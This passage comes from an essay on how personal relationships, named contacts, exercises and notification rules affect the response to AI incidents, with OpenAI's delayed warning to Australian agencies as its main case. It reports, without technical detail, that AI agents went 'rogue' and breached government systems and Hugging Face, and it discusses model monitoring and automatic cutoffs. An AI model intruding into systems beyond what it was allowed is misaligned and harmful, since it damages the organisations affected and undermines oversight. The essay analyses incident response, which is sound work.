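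The 29 days in between are harder to judge. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. An engineer with a friend in Canberra might have called in August anyway, or might have waited for the same reason. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon was also asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". He faulted the company's judgment and procedures, and did not mention a lack of personal contacts.

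OpenAI also had staff in Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, contacted them on September 16, the day after it heard of the breach. OpenAI could presumably have delivered its warning through the same staff.

Existing contacts within the Australian government made some difference. On September 16, Services Australia decided that its head of information security, Garrett McDonald, would tell the minister's office about the breach at a regular meeting the next day. The meeting gave him an easy way to raise the matter, but it may also have made an immediate call seem unnecessary. On Saturday, September 19, eight days after staff had first seen the email, someone in the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. It had not, and the institute's general manager was soon in touch with him.

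OpenAI was much faster the next time. Around the end of September, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring of OpenAI's models during tests, and said the company would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. Public anger and the contacts OpenAI had made in September may have helped too, but monitoring and a simple rule to notify early can plausibly explain most of the improvement.

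By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It could hardly have formed personal relationships at all of them in advance, because nobody knew where the agents would go.

### Rivals' support for slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Within days, Sam Altman said he agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

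These men were hardly friends. They ran competing companies, and Musk had fought OpenAI in court that spring. Their quick agreement is weak evidence that rivals can take the same side in public without a good relationship, at least when they give up little by doing so.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Each company can keep that promise whatever the other does. Agreeing to slow down would require much more, because each would also need to know what the other was training and believe that it would stop. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies that slowed down would therefore have to worry about one that did not. Personal trust might help with such an agreement, but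 inspections would probably reassure a competitor more.

### Differences from earlier crises

Nobody knows when a crunch period will begin, so the contacts people make now may have changed jobs by then, and their organizations may no longer exist. gabsherm notes that the American AI Safety Institute now has a narrower mission, and that two federal advisory bodies have gone dormant or closed. Anyone who spent years getting to know the staff of these bodies may have lost much of the benefit.

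Rivalry is a more serious difference, because the central bankers of 2008 all wanted the panic to end, whereas an AI company may gain from a competitor's setback. Chatham House regards current conditions as "highly unfavourable" for agreements among companies on how to act in a crisis. It suggests starting with work that looks apolitical, such as gathering evidence, and thinks joint response teams are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence. Relationships are easiest to build among allies, but allies probably need them less than opponents such as the United States and China do.

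Antitrust law may limit what friends at competing companies can do for each other. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. A warning about a security flaw carries much less legal risk than a conversation about release dates. Private dinners could add to the risk, since a court might treat them as an opportunity to collude. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the limits themselves or by explicitly permitting some kinds of cooperation. Chatham House suggests that companies share anonymous or combined data where competition prevents them from sharing details.

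Some AI incidents will also move too fast for a phone call to matter. The intrusion at Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI's first alert. Chatham House recommends automatic cutoffs for dangerous model outputs and emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions. Friends could still help explain an incident or plan the next step afterwards. Decisions about whether to train or release a model usually leave more time, so relationships may matter more for those.

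Safety staff who befriend a company may become reluctant to criticize it. A researcher who depends on the company for access to its models also has a professional reason to stay on good terms. This could resemble the cultural capture that researchers considered in Geithner's case. The Medicare messages show, in a mild form, how both sides can benefit from silence. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicize the breach "without mutual agreement". He may only have wanted time to secure the system, but a similar understanding between friends could keep the public from learning about a danger.

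### Meetings, exercises, secondments, contacts and rules

Organizations can prepare in several ways, including secondments, in which an employee temporarily works for another organization. The ratings below are rough judgments because nobody has compared these options directly.

| Option | Main cost | When people leave | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal meetings | Travel and senior people's time | Most of the benefit goes with them | Judging a counterpart and sharing confidential hints |
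| Joint exercises | Planning and staff time, repeated regularly | Improved plans remain | Practicing roles and finding gaps |
| Secondments | Months of someone's work, and a risk of capture | Some knowledge remains in both organizations | Passing on complex knowledge |
| Named contacts | An up-to-date list and staff on duty | A successor takes over the number | Getting the first call answered |
| Notification rules | Long negotiations, monitoring and enforcement | The duty remains | Making sure that somebody calls |

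In the Medicare case, a named contact would mainly have saved the 36 hours the notice sat in the inbox. A rule requiring notification within two days of discovery could have saved about 27 of the 29 days OpenAI waited. Neither would have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, so better monitoring might have saved the most time.

Rules can also create delays. OpenAI's incident-reporting framework, published on September 16, put cases that affected another organization on a "Slow Track" for public disclosure, Tom's Hardware reports. There were security reasons for this, but rules should set a separate, much shorter deadline for telling the victim. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting law, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. An Australian law would apply only within the country's jurisdiction, and a company would still have to recognize an incident before it could report it.

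Secondments are probably most valuable where a written rule is not enough. An official who had worked alongside a company's testing team could more easily tell whether an alarming result was a real danger or a flaw in the test. But the official might also hope to work for the company one day. Sending several people for short periods, and temporarily barring them from decisions about their former hosts, would reduce the risk of bias but make the program more expensive.

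Exercises can be small and cost almost nothing. To test a contact list, for example, someone can send a mock warning at night, without notice, and time how long it takes to reach a person who can act on it. Such a test at Services Australia could have revealed by September that staff checked the inbox only once a day.
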